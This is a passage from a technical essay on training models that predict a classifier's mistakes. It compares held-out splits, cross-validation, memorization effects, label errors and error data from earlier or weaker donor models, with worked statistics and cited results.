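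The held-out set therefore did as well with 15% fewer errors and a ninth of the images. That suggests the kind of error matters as well as the number. But this is one comparison on one dataset, with no repeated runs reported, and a difference of 0.17 points could easily be chance. ConfidNet's graded target also lets it learn from correct predictions, so the number of errors doesn't measure all the information it had. In the training-set column, the 73.68% for CIFAR-100 is after fine-tuning the feature layers (it was 72.68% before), while the 43.94% for the convolutional network on MNIST is without fine-tuning. If the held-out run on CIFAR-100 also skipped fine-tuning, it should be compared with the 72.68%, which makes its advantage 1.17 points.

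Corbière and colleagues suggest that held-out data could help when the base model has low or middling accuracy. In the longer journal version, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), they still train the failure predictor on the base model's training set.

Machine translation offers a second, looser comparison. In *Disentangling Uncertainty in Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zerva, Glushkova and colleagues (2022) predicted the errors of COMET, a model that scores translation quality. They measured each error as the distance between COMET's score and a human's. COMET had been trained on data from the 2017 to 2019 rounds of WMT, a yearly translation competition. The researchers trained a second network of the same design on COMET's errors in the 2020 data, which they split so that no document appeared in both training and testing. The loss was ε²/(2u²)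 + ½ ln u², where ε is the true error and u is the predicted error. It is smallest when u² equals the average squared error on similar translations.

The model trained on held-out errors reached a correlation of 0.182 between predicted and actual error. Two common methods that measure how much several versions of a model disagree got 0.106 and 0.134. A single COMET model that learned to predict its own error variance during ordinary training, with no separate set of errors, got 0.177. On the 2021 data, which used more detailed human ratings, that model did slightly better than the one trained on held-out errors, with 0.307 against 0.285. So the held-out errors brought little or no gain over ordinary training. One possible reason is that human quality scores are noisy and COMET can't fit them exactly, which would leave its training errors fairly informative.

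### Why the number of errors matters more than the number of examples

Even a held-out set of 50,000 images gives g only 50 mistakes to learn from if f is right on the other 49,950. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, shows that in such cases the number of mistakes determines how precisely g can be estimated.

Logistic regression models the log-odds of a mistake as α + β·x, where α is the intercept and β holds one coefficient for each feature of x. Wang lets α fall as the number of examples n grows, so that mistakes become a vanishing share of the data while their number n₁ still increases. The error in the estimated coefficients then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₁, whereas the textbook rate for events that aren't rare is 1/√n. An example on which f errs with probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p), which is almost p when p is small,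 so the total information is roughly proportional to the sum of p over all examples, which is the expected number of mistakes.

By this argument, 5,000 images with an error rate of 1% are about as useful as 50,000 with an error rate of 0.1%, and a held-out set of fixed size becomes less useful as f improves.

Wang also proves that engineers can discard most of the correct predictions without losing precision in the limit, provided the ones they keep still greatly outnumber the mistakes. They must then add ln π to the fitted constant, where π is the share of correct predictions they kept. With π = 0.1, for example, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 0.09. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) refines this by keeping every mistake and letting the chance of keeping a correct prediction vary with the input. Discarding correct predictions reduces the computing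 time needed to train g but not the amount of labelling, because engineers need the labels to know which predictions are correct.

The opposite approach, repeating the mistakes until there are as many of them as correct predictions, can make the estimates less precise. This agrees with Qu and colleagues' result on MNIST, where showing ConfidNet the mistakes more often lowered its AUPR-Error.

The theorem is only a guide for real failure predictors. It assumes that the logistic form is correct and that β stays the same as mistakes get rarer, so it treats a better f as cutting the odds of a mistake by the same factor on every input. In practice, a better f stops making some kinds of mistake but still makes others. The theorem also doesn't cover a g like ConfidNet, which has far more weights than there are mistakes to fit them to.

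Testing g has the same problem. A standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the standard error of an AUROC of A, measured on m mistakes and n correct predictions:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the probability that two random mistakes both score higher than a random correct prediction. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the probability that one random mistake scores higher than two random correct predictions. At an AUROC of 0.90, the formula gives:

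| Mistakes | Correct predictions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,950 | 0.029 |
| 50 | 49,950 | 0.029 |
| 500 | 49,500 | 0.009 |

Ten times as many correct predictions make no visible difference, because the formula reduces to about 0.21/√m when n is much larger than m.

With 50 mistakes, a measured AUROC of 0.90 is compatible with a true value from about 0.84 to 0.96. ConfidNet beat f's top probability by 0.006 on both CIFAR datasets, a difference that a test with 50 mistakes would be very unlikely to detect. Scoring both methods on the same images helps somewhat, because part of the sampling error cancels. But the engineers can't test g on the mistakes it trained on, so they have to divide the 50. If they use half for testing, the standard error rises to about 0.04.

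### What a held-out example costs

Holding out more data would supply more errors, but it would leave less data for training f. Corbière and colleagues give this as their reason for not enlarging the validation set.

To see the size of the trade-off, suppose f has an error rate of 5% when it trains on all 50,000 available images, and that doubling the training set cuts its error rate by a fifth. (Both numbers are invented, and real learning curves vary a lot.)

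| Share held out | Error rate of f | Held-out errors | Extra mistakes per million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.17% | 260 | 1,700 |
| 20% | 5.37% | 540 | 3,700 |
| 50% | 6.25% | 1,560 | 12,500 |

For the 10% split to be worthwhile, g has to catch at least 1,700 more mistakes per million inputs than f's top probability would catch with the same number of handovers, which is only about 3% of all f's mistakes. With the 50% split, the additional catches have to equal 20% of f's mistakes. Under these assumptions large splits are a poor choice, because moving from 10% to 50% gives g six times as many errors to learn from and makes its estimates about two and a half times as precise, but the extra mistakes f makes from having less training data rise more than sevenfold.

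Holding data out takes no training data away from f if its developers were never going to train on that data. This is usually the case with language models. *Generalized Correctness Models* has models such as Gemma 3 27B, which Google had already trained, answer questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. The questions, the answers and a mark for whether each answer was right make up a "correctness dataset". The study keeps 25% of it, about 3,500 examples, for testing the failure predictor, and 5% for converting the predictor's scores into calibrated probabilities.

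Gemma got 78.8% of MMLU right, so the test portion contains about 740 mistakes. If the remaining 70% is used for training, it contains about 2,000. That is plenty compared with MNIST, but a model that got 95% right would make only about 175 mistakes in the test portion.

A failure predictor in this study can train on several language models' answers to the same questions, so the split has to be by question. Otherwise g might train on one model's answer to a question and be tested on another's, and do well by memorizing the right answer. A harder problem is that someone who downloads a language model usually can't check what it trained on. If f's training text included the benchmark questions with their answers, f's mistakes on those questions are in-sample errors.

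Each example can also be used twice. When labelled data arrives gradually, Lahlou and colleagues record f's loss on each new example before adding it to f's training set, so every recorded loss is out-of-sample and no example is permanently withheld from training. However, the recorded errors come from earlier versions of f. Splitting the data into folds, with a separate copy of f for each, also makes every example available, but the errors come from models that nobody will deploy.

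### Which mistakes a held-out split contains

A random split contains f's mistakes in roughly the proportions in which they occur on such data. An operator wants this if all mistakes are equally serious, but usually they aren't, and the common ones tend to be mild. Vasudevan and colleagues also rated the severity of the 378 mistakes left after their review. They called 40.7% "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who knows the class definitions, and 59.3% "minor", such as taking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees (both are large white dogs). A g trained on these mistakes would learn more from confusions between dog breeds than from cases like the dough that the network called a jigsaw puzzle.

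A held-out set may contain no errors from rare subgroups. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a scene at night and f gets 30% of those wrong. A held-out set of 5,000 images will contain, on average, five night scenes and 1.5 mistakes on them, and there is a 22% chance that it contains no such mistakes. In that case, any night scenes in the set are all labeled correct, so g learns, if anything, that they are safe. A set ten times as large would almost certainly include some mistakes on night scenes. Engineers could also deliberately collect more night scenes for the held-out set and give them less weight when training g, so that g's scores still reflect the true proportions.

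#### Label errors

As f improves, it makes fewer real mistakes but the label errors remain, so mislabelled images make up a growing share of g's positive examples.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated the share of wrong labels in the test sets of ten common datasets. It was 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for ImageNet. These figures are lower bounds, because people checked only the examples that an algorithm had flagged. On CIFAR-10, wrong labels at the 0.54% rate could account for up to 11% of the apparent mistakes of a classifier with a 5% error rate, and more than half if the error rate is 1%.

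The ImageNet review supports the same conclusion. Of the 676 apparent mistakes, 221 were answers that no model in an earlier survey had given for those images. The panel decided that the network was right or the recorded label was wrong in 140 of these (63%). So an unusual answer from a strong model was more likely to reflect a fault in the labels than a mistake by the model.

Northcutt and colleagues found that label errors are mainly systematic, so g can learn to recognise the images that annotators tend to get wrong. It will then send correct predictions to a clerk. The test set doesn't reveal this fault, because it normally contains the same kind of label errors and counts these predictions as failures that g caught. Random label errors would raise all of g's scores a little and do limited harm to the ranking.

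Removing label errors automatically is difficult. The algorithm used by Northcutt and colleagues flags examples where a model that hasn't trained on them gives a much higher probability to some other class than to the recorded one. Confident mistakes on held-out data also fit this description, and those are the mistakes g is most needed for. On ImageNet the algorithm flagged 5,440 images. Five people reviewed each image, and they upheld the recorded label on 2,524. An engineer who deleted everything flagged would therefore lose many correctly labeled images, probably including many of f's most confident mistakes.

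People therefore have to check the flagged examples. This is practical if they check only f's apparent mistakes, and a CIFAR-100 split would contain about 1,700 of them. New labels help. In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), human raters judged predictions that counted as mistakes under either the original labels or a new, more careful set. They found correct predictions in both groups, but far more often among the "mistakes" under the original labels.

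Checking only the apparent mistakes misses examples where f gives the same wrong answer as the annotator. These examples count as correct, so real mistakes are missing from g's positive examples. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduce systematic label errors more than smaller ones do.

#### Inputs that the split does not cover

A random split can't contain anything the original dataset lacks. If the photographs come from one camera in clear weather, so do the held-out errors. Splitting by date or by place can help, because the held-out part then contains some of the change f will face. Zerva and colleagues, for example, split by competition year. Their error predictor gave higher average uncertainty to translations of TED talks than to translations of news, the more familiar material, while the two disagreement methods did the reverse. That is encouraging, but a higher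 average doesn't show whether the predictor picked out the right translations.

This problem is more serious for a policy that controls a vehicle or robot, because the policy's mistakes change the inputs it receives next. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a network to steer a simulated racing car from camera images by imitating a reference driver. The reference driver was a set of rules with access to the full state of the simulator. They added a failure predictor, the safety policy, which uses features from the steering network to determine whether the reference driver should take over.

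An image counts as unsafe (a positive example) if the network's steering angle differs from the reference driver's by more than 0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhang and Cho chose this threshold so that about 20% of the initial training examples would be unsafe. Mistakes are not scarce here because steering error is a matter of degree, so the engineer can decide how large a deviation counts as a mistake. But most of these deviations are presumably harmless, and an operator really wants to predict crashes.

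Zhang and Cho collected separate driving data for the safety policy and argue that this makes the policy more robust to unseen situations. But their algorithm trains the policy on both this data and the steering network's training data, so some of the policy's examples were in-sample for the network. They didn't test how much the separate data contributed.

In the simulator, the steering network with the safety policy drove on three test tracks without failure, handing over to the reference driver 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic. Without the safety policy, the same network did not drive well. No experiment compared the policy with handing over at random moments, so we can't tell how well it chose when to hand over.

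The reference driver drove the car for both initial datasets. A good driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so neither dataset shows much of how the steering network behaves there. Zhang and Cho's method, SafeDAgger, therefore collects new images while the steering network drives, with handovers to the reference driver. It keeps the images that the safety policy flags as unsafe, gets the reference driver's steering angle for those, and retrains both networks on the enlarged dataset. In their experiments, the car needed the reference driver less with each round.

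Labelling only the flagged images saves a lot of work, as intended. But if the safety policy wrongly trusts the steering network in some situation, images from that situation never enter the dataset, and later rounds have no direct evidence to correct the error. The post office would have the same problem if it labelled only the letters that g sent to a clerk. Labelling a small random sample of the unflagged letters too would let the engineers find some of the mistakes that g missed.

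## Are cross-validated errors the deployed model's errors?

Holding out data leaves f with fewer training examples, and a small held-out split may contain too few mistakes to train the failure predictor. Cross-validation avoids this trade-off by holding out each part of the data in turn. Every labelled example gets an out-of-sample prediction, and f can still train on all of them. However, the engineers must train several extra models, and the mistakes they collect are made by those models, not by f.

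With 50,000 labelled examples and five folds, the steps are:

1. Divide the examples at random into five folds of 10,000.
2. Train a copy of f on four of the folds (40,000 examples), using f's architecture and training settings.
3. Run the copy on the fifth fold and record e(x) for each example.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with a fresh copy for each of the other four folds.
5. Train f on all 50,000 examples. This is the model that goes into use.
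6. Train g on the 50,000 recorded labels.

If the copies, or fold models, get 8% of the left-out examples wrong, g has 4,000 positive examples. A single 10% split would supply about 400 at the same error rate. By Wang's square-root rule, ten times as many positive examples should make g's estimates about three times as precise. The five extra training runs each use 80% of the data, so together they take about four times as much computing as training f once. That is practical for a digit reader, but hardly anyone would train a large language model five more times.

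### Where the method comes from

Training a second model on cross-validated predictions goes back at least to Wolpert's *Stacked Generalization* (1992). Wolpert wanted to find how a learning algorithm tends to go wrong on a particular dataset and correct for it. In the main form of the method, the second model learns to combine the predictions of several models into a better prediction.

The paper also describes a version of stacking for a single model, and this version is already an error predictor. It leaves out one example, trains the model on the rest, and records the model's error on the left-out example, repeating this for every example. A second model learns to predict the error from the input and from the vector between that input and its nearest neighbour in the remaining data. Wolpert then retrains the first model on all the data and uses the predicted error to correct its guesses.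 In a footnote, he points out that stacking assumes that performance on left-out parts of the data is an accurate guide to how a model trained on the whole dataset will generalise.

Platt scaling applies a similar idea to confidence scores. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that returns a score z, positive for one class and negative for the other, but no probability. To provide a probability that later processing steps could use, Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, trains the SVM and then fits the curve 1/(1 + exp(Az + B)) to its outputs. Fitting A and B on the SVM's own training examples would probably make the curve too steep, because training pushes those examples away from the boundary. The toolbox described in *The Spider Objects* finds A and B by cross-validation, with three folds by default.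 Because the method fits only two numbers, it can learn from far fewer mistakes than a neural network g would need.

An early example with many more parameters comes from parsing. A parser turns a sentence into a tree that shows its grammar. In *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing* (2000), Collins trained a second model to improve the ranking of an existing parser's candidate trees. Collins and Koo (2005) describe how they collected the candidates in *Discriminative Reranking for NLP*. They divided 36,000 training sentences into 18 chunks of 2,000 and parsed each chunk with a parser trained on the other 34,000 sentences, because the parser would otherwise be unrealistically good on the training sentences. A reranker trained on parses of sentences the parser had already seen would presumably learn to trust the parser's first choice too much.

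Collins and Koo parsed the final test sentences with a parser trained on all 40,000 available sentences. The reranker had not trained on this parser's output, but it still improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. So the lessons from the fold models' mistakes applied, at least in part, to a parser with somewhat more training data. They didn't report a reranker trained on in-sample parses, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using folds.

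The Natural Language Understanding Wiki quotes two later papers that used the same procedure, under the name "jackknifing", to tag words with their parts of speech. In one of them, models trained on nine of the ten folds tagged the training sentences, while a model trained on all ten tagged the test sentences.

### How many mistakes do two models share?

The deployed model f usually doesn't repeat an out-of-fold error on the same example. When a fold model misreads a closed 4, f probably reads that 4 correctly, because f trained on it. For g to be accurate, f has to fail on similar new inputs about as often as the fold models did. Its failure rate on those inputs may differ, because the fold models had less training data and any two training runs lead to somewhat different mistakes.

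The effect of training on less data is fairly easy to measure. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 on all of the CIFAR-100 training data and got a test error rate of 24.1%. When they trained on a random 70% of the data, the average rate was 27.7%, or about 15% more mistakes. With five folds each model trains on 80% of the data, and with ten folds on 90%, so the excess would be smaller, but ten folds need twice as many runs as five. If the extra mistakes were spread evenly over all kinds of input, the engineers could correct g's scores with a small labelled sample.

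To see how much the mistakes themselves differ, suppose f is wrong on a share e of fresh inputs, a fold model is wrong on a share e′, and the two give different answers on a share d. Let s be the share of inputs on which both are wrong. Then only f is wrong on e − s, and only the fold model is wrong on e′ − s. If exactly one of them is wrong, their answers must differ, so

d ≥ (e − s) + (e′ − s), and therefore s ≥ (e + e′ − d)/2.

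If e, e′ and d are all 6%, then s is at least 3%, so the fold model also errs on at least half of the inputs that f gets wrong. The bound is exact with only two classes, because two wrong answers to the same input are always the same. With more classes, the models can give different wrong answers to the same input. When they do, d rises without lowering s, so the true overlap is larger than the bound.

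#### Disagreement and test error

The example assumed that two models disagree about as often as each of them errs. Two models with the same error rate e could disagree at any rate from 0, if they make identical errors, to 2e, if they never err on the same example. But Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that the disagreement rate was close to e on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They trained pairs of networks, some on separate halves of the data and others on the same data with a different starting point or order of examples.

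The test error was typically 0.9 to 1 times the disagreement rate for networks trained on separate halves of the data, and 1 to 1.3 times for networks trained on the same data. The bound then gives a minimum overlap in mistakes of 44% to 50% in the first case and 50% to 62% in the second. A fold model trains on a subset of f's data, so its overlap with f should fall between these two cases.

Jiang and colleagues also explain why disagreement and error might match. Suppose that, for each digit in a badly written group, 90% of training runs would read it as a 4 and 10% as a 9. If the runs are well calibrated as a group, 90% of these digits really are 4s and 10% are 9s. A single run misreads a tenth of the 4s and nine-tenths of the 9s, or 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the digits. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, which is also 18%. Both are wrong on 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 =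 9% of the digits, which is half of each run's mistakes.

The runs in this example share only half of their mistakes, but this does no harm. A g trained on one run's mistakes learns that letters of this sort fail 18% of the time, which is also the right rate for any other run. The mistakes the runs don't share come from chance differences between them, which g couldn't have predicted from the letter.

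The differences do matter if they affect a recognisable kind of input. By chance, f might misclassify most 4s with a long tail, while the fold models classify nearly all of them correctly. A g trained on the fold models' mistakes would then predict that f is right on long-tailed 4s. We can't tell how often this happens from the overlap bound, because it is based on the number of shared mistakes and doesn't show whether the unshared ones have anything in common.

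Disagreement between networks also doesn't always match their error. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the calibration of a group of networks can get worse as their disagreement increases, which is when engineers would most like to rely on the match. Checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels. Jiang and colleagues found exceptions on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error in most combinations of training and test styles, but not when networks trained on photographs classified cartoons or sketches, or when networks trained on sketches classified photographs.

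Engineers can measure d without labels, so they don't have to assume a value for it. Suppose f and a fold model have error rates of 7% and 8% and disagree on 7% of a batch of new letters. They then share mistakes on at least 4% of the letters, which is at least 57% of f's mistakes. The letters have to be new because f is nearly always right on its training examples, so almost every mistake by the fold model there would count as a disagreement.

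### Mistakes that memorization hides

Folds reveal the examples that f gets right only because it trained on them. Feldman and Zhang define how much a training algorithm memorizes an example as the difference between two probabilities:

mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training on all the data) − P(correct on example i after training on all the data except i).

Both probabilities are averages over the randomness of training. If the algorithm always fits its training data, the first is 1, so mem(i) is the rate at which models trained without example i get it wrong. Five-fold cross-validation tests each example once on a model trained without it, so the chance of an error on example i is roughly mem(i).

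Applying the definition directly to 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on ImageNet, each on a random 70% subset of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training examples scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3.

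At their average error rate of 27.7%, these CIFAR-100 networks would make nearly 14,000 out-of-fold errors, compared with about 2,000 in-sample errors for the VGG-16 described earlier. The networks differ, but memorization explains most of the gap.

Typical examples of a class had memorization scores near 0, while examples with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled. So cross-validation recovers many mistakes on rare subgroups and confusable classes that are missing from in-sample errors. In the earlier example, cross-validation should find about 15 mistakes on night scenes, compared with 1.5 for a 10% split. It can also recover mistakes caused by misleading cues, such as a mistake on an image of a desk without a computer that f has memorized as an exception.

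Label errors also reappear among the cross-validated errors, because the fold model has not trained on the wrong labels of the left-out examples. If CIFAR-100's training labels are wrong as often as its test labels, mislabeled examples could account for up to a fifth of the 14,000 errors.

#### Why folds overstate the risk for rare inputs

Leaving out a memorized example can make a fold model much less accurate than f on similar inputs. Feldman and Zhang searched CIFAR-100 for pairs of a memorized training image and a test image of the same class, where including the training image raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images, 774 of which depended this strongly on only one training image.

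When they trained networks without the training images in these pairs, the error rate on the 888 test images rose from 27.9% to 54.6%.

Suppose the post office has a single training example of a 7 with a wavy crossbar. The fold model tested on that 7 was trained on no wavy 7s and is likely to misread it, so g learns that wavy 7s are risky. But f trained on the example and may read new wavy 7s quite well. If the rates were like those for the 888 test images, g's scores for such 7s would be about twice as high as they should be. This is probably an extreme case, because Feldman and Zhang selected pairs with a large effect. Still, it suggests that having less training data raises the error rate most for the rarest kinds of input, so lowering all of g's scores by the same factor won't correct the problem.

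This error is at least in the cautious direction. It sends the clerk some letters that the machine could have read, whereas a g trained on in-sample errors would let misread letters through.

### Related examples belong in the same fold

Random folds can also make mistakes look too rare. Feldman and Zhang found that training images with an effect of more than 40 percentage points on a test image were almost always near duplicates of it or came from the same set of photographs. CIFAR-100 contains many near duplicates. With five random folds, two copies of an image land in different folds 80% of the time. Each copy then helps a fold model classify the other correctly, so g is trained on e(x) = 0 for both, even though f might well fail on a comparable image that has no duplicate in the training data.

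The remedy is to assign whole groups of related examples to a fold. For example, all scans of one patient should go into the same fold, as should all frames of one video recording. The right grouping depends on what will be new when f is in use. If the post office expects letters from writers who are not in the training data, it should keep each writer's letters in one fold. If most of its letters come from the same few hundred businesses that supplied the training data, splitting them at random gives a more realistic error rate.

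Grouping makes the fold models worse than f on types of scene that appear in only a few recordings. If all the night scenes come from two recordings, for example, leaving one out halves the night scenes available for training.

### Features from different fold models do not match

If g takes f's hidden features as input instead of x, as ConfidNet does, it has an additional problem because each fold model learns its own features. The 37th value in a hidden layer might respond to closed loops in one fold model and to thick strokes in another. Training doesn't tie a unit to a particular role, since swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. If engineers pool the features of five fold models, g trains on five different representations, but its input in deployment is a sixth, from f.

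A tempting solution is to train the feature layers once on all the data and refit only the last layer for each fold. All the folds then share the same features, and training is far cheaper. Feldman and Zhang tried this on CIFAR-100 to speed up their memorization estimates. It reduced training time by a factor of 720, but almost all of the memorization disappeared:

| What they trained on each 70% subset | Test accuracy | Examples with memorization above 0.25 |
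|---|---|---|
| Whole ResNet-50 | 72.3% | 18,099 |
| Last layer only, on features trained on all the data | 75.8% | 38 |

The features had already adapted to the left-out examples, so a new last layer could classify those examples correctly without training on them. Folds built this way would therefore yield mostly in-sample errors. The result also supports the earlier suspicion that training changes the features ConfidNet receives for the training images, not just the last layer's response to them. The shortcut should be safer if the feature layers come from a network that didn't train on any of the examples, such as one pre-trained on other data.

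Engineers could also combine the out-of-fold labels with features computed by f. Those features would still be in-sample, so they would differ from the features g receives in deployment.

It is safer to give g only quantities that mean the same thing in every fold. The image qualifies, and so do the output probabilities, because the fourth output always stands for the same class. There is some evidence that these probabilities are informative. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (1999) found that stacking worked best when the second model received the first models' confidences as well as their predictions.

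### Approximating leave-one-out

Leaving out one example at a time, as Wolpert did, would nearly remove the gap in training data, since each model would train on 49,999 of 50,000 examples, but it would take 50,000 training runs. For some simple models, a formula gives the same result without retraining. In linear regression, the error on a left-out example is r/(1 − h), where r is its in-sample error and h is its leverage, which measures how much the example's target value affects its own prediction. With a leverage of 0.9, an in-sample error of 0.1 becomes a leave-one-out error of 1.0.

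When the model fits all its training data exactly, r is 0 and h is 1, so the formula gives 0/0. Influence functions extend the idea to neural networks by using the slope and curvature of the loss to estimate how the weights would change without an example. Feldman and Zhang note that a well-known version by Koh and Liang assumes that training has reached an optimum. Large networks also have a problem similar to the one in linear regression. The loss on a memorized example is nearly flat, so the estimate probably depends heavily on small errors in the measured curvature. Memorized examples are also the ones for which g most needs an out-of-sample result.

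Random subsets are a more dependable approximation, but they take a lot of compute. They also give g a graded target, the share of models that got an example wrong when they trained without it. Feldman and Zhang published their estimates for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found on CIFAR-100 that the estimates were similar for different architectures, especially those with similar accuracy. An engineer working with either dataset could therefore try these estimates as targets for g before training any fold models.

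### Leaving out whole classes

Random folds, like a single random split, hold out only inputs that resemble the training data. Lahlou and colleagues change what the folds leave out so that some held-out inputs differ from the training data.

DEUP's general procedure, Algorithm 2, resembles ordinary cross-validation. It splits the initial data into K random subsets, trains a new predictor on K − 1 of them, and records its loss on the remaining one. It then repeats this with a new random split until the error predictor has enough examples. Because each round tests only one subset before the data is split again, some examples are tested several times and others not at all. After five rounds with K = 5, about a third of the examples have not been tested (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

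DEUP deals with mismatched features by describing each input in relation to the data behind the current predictor. One feature is the input's estimated density, meaning how common such inputs are in that data. Another is the model variance, which measures how much the predictions of plausible models would differ. A third is the flag for whether the input was in the training set. These quantities have roughly the same meaning for every fold model and for f. (Wolpert's vector to the nearest neighbour served a similar purpose.)

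In their image experiment, Lahlou and colleagues split CIFAR-10 by class. Each of five fold models trained on eight classes, and the other two supplied its out-of-sample examples. The networks gave a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so the right response to an image from a missing class was a low probability for every class. A fold model trained without trucks got a high loss if it confidently labelled a truck as a car. The researchers then trained f on all ten classes.

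Class-based folds train the error predictor to predict failures on unfamiliar objects, which random folds can't do. But they leave out ordinary mistakes, such as classifying a cat as a dog, because each fold model trained on every available image of its eight classes, leaving no new images of those classes to test it on. Engineers who want both kinds of mistake could combine class-based folds with random ones, but g's scores would then depend on the proportions they chose.

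Lahlou and colleagues tested f on the house numbers of SVHN, none of which belong to a CIFAR-10 class. They measured the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and f's actual loss, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Method | Base model ResNet-18 | Base model ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| DEUP with density, variance and flag | 0.426 | 0.465 |
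| DEUP with density and variance | 0.419 | 0.447 |
| DEUP with image, density and variance | 0.382 | 0.397 |
| DEUP with image alone | 0.352 | 0.376 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.381 | 0.401 |

With ResNet-18, the best version of DEUP ranked unfamiliar images by f's loss better than the ensemble did, scoring 0.426 to the ensemble's 0.381. It was no better at recognising unfamiliar images, since both had an AUROC of 0.933 for separating SVHN images from CIFAR-10 images. That AUROC doesn't measure how well a score separates mistakes from correct predictions.

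The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the folds, because it has no version of DEUP that uses the same features but is trained on in-sample errors, random folds or a single held-out split. The choice of features alone moved the ResNet-18 result from 0.352 to 0.426, a larger difference than DEUP's lead over the ensemble. DEUP took its variance feature from DUE, a method that adds a Gaussian process to a neural network, and that variance reached 0.378 without any error predictor. An error predictor trained on the fold errors with only the image as input did worse than this variance alone. When Lahlou and colleagues distorted CIFAR-10 test images with blur, noise and other corruptions, DEUP's scores followed f's errors more closely than the other methods' scores did for every type of corruption, but they didn't test how much of this came from the folds either.

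## Can errors be taken from weaker, earlier or other models?

If f makes too few mistakes to learn from, engineers can collect them from a model that makes more, such as an earlier version of f, a smaller network or another company's language model. Cross-validation also collects mistakes from other models, but engineers make those fold models as similar to f as they can. Here the model has to differ from f so that it fails more often.

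All these methods assume that the donor fails where f fails, only more often. Let p(x) be the share of inputs resembling x that f gets wrong, and q(x) the share that the donor gets wrong. A predictor g trained on the donor's mistakes learns q. It ranks inputs correctly for f if q(x) is greater than q(x′) whenever p(x) is greater than p(x′). For example, if q is ten times p everywhere, g ranks inputs correctly but its scores are ten times too high, which is easy to correct.

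As with fold models, the donor and f needn't misread the same digits, as long as they find the same kinds of digit hard. The trouble starts when f has outgrown a whole kind of mistake. Suppose the post office takes an early version of its digit reader as the donor and runs both models on 10,000 new digits (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of digit | Number | Donor's mistakes | Mistakes of f |
|---|---|---|---|
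| Slanted | 600 | 360 | 3 |
| Closed 4s | 300 | 150 | 100 |
| Next to a company logo | 100 | 2 | 30 |
| All others | 9,000 | 90 | 9 |

Later training taught f to read slanted digits, but also to guess a digit from the logo beside it, a misleading cue the donor had not yet learned. A g that learns the donor's error rates ranks slanted digits highest. If a clerk has time to check 400 digits, all 400 will be slanted, and the clerk will find about 2 of f's 142 mistakes. A g that learned f's own error rates would send the clerk the closed 4s and the logo digits, and the clerk would find 130 of the mistakes.

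The difference barely shows in AUROC, because both versions of g rank most of the mistakes above the 9,000 ordinary digits. AUROC is 90% for the g trained on the donor and 95% for the better one.

### Earlier versions of the same model

The versions of f that exist briefly during training can supply errors with the least extra computation. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2020) used them in *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* without saving any. They trained image classifiers for 300 epochs, or passes over the training set, and recorded in each epoch whether the network classified each image correctly. This adds almost no computation because training makes the predictions anyway. They used the share of epochs with a correct prediction, c, as a target for confidence. For example, a clear 3 that f classified correctly in 297 epochs has c = 0.99, and a closed 4 that it classified correctly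 in 210 has c = 0.70, even if f gets both right at the end.

Moon and colleagues don't train a separate g. They change the training of f itself, so that its own confidence follows c. For a pair of images, let i be the one with the higher c, and let κ be f's confidence, such as its top probability. The added loss is

max(0, (cᵢ − cⱼ) − (κᵢ − κⱼ)).

For the 3 and the 4, the loss is zero only if f's confidence is at least 0.29 higher for the 3 than for the 4. If f gives them 0.98 and 0.95, the loss is 0.26. A pair of images that f always got right adds nothing to the loss, which matters because most training images are like that.

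The results below are for a 110-layer ResNet, averaged over five runs. The last two columns give the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible acceptance rate, so lower is better.

| Dataset | AUPR-Error, ordinary training | AUPR-Error, with ranking loss | Average error, ordinary training | Average error, with ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.7% | 45.2% | 0.91% | 0.60% |
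| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 8.72% | 7.36% |
| SVHN | 38.8% | 43.5% | 0.80% | 0.43% |

Both measures improved for all nine combinations of dataset and architecture, though some gains in AUPR-Error were smaller than the variation between runs. The ranking loss also made the CIFAR-100 network slightly more accurate, which by itself lowers the average error. Moon and colleagues therefore subtracted the lowest average error possible at each network's accuracy, and the remainder still fell from 4.65% to 3.69%. In all nine cases, the method also had a lower average error than averaging the probabilities from ten saved versions of f, though sometimes only slightly.

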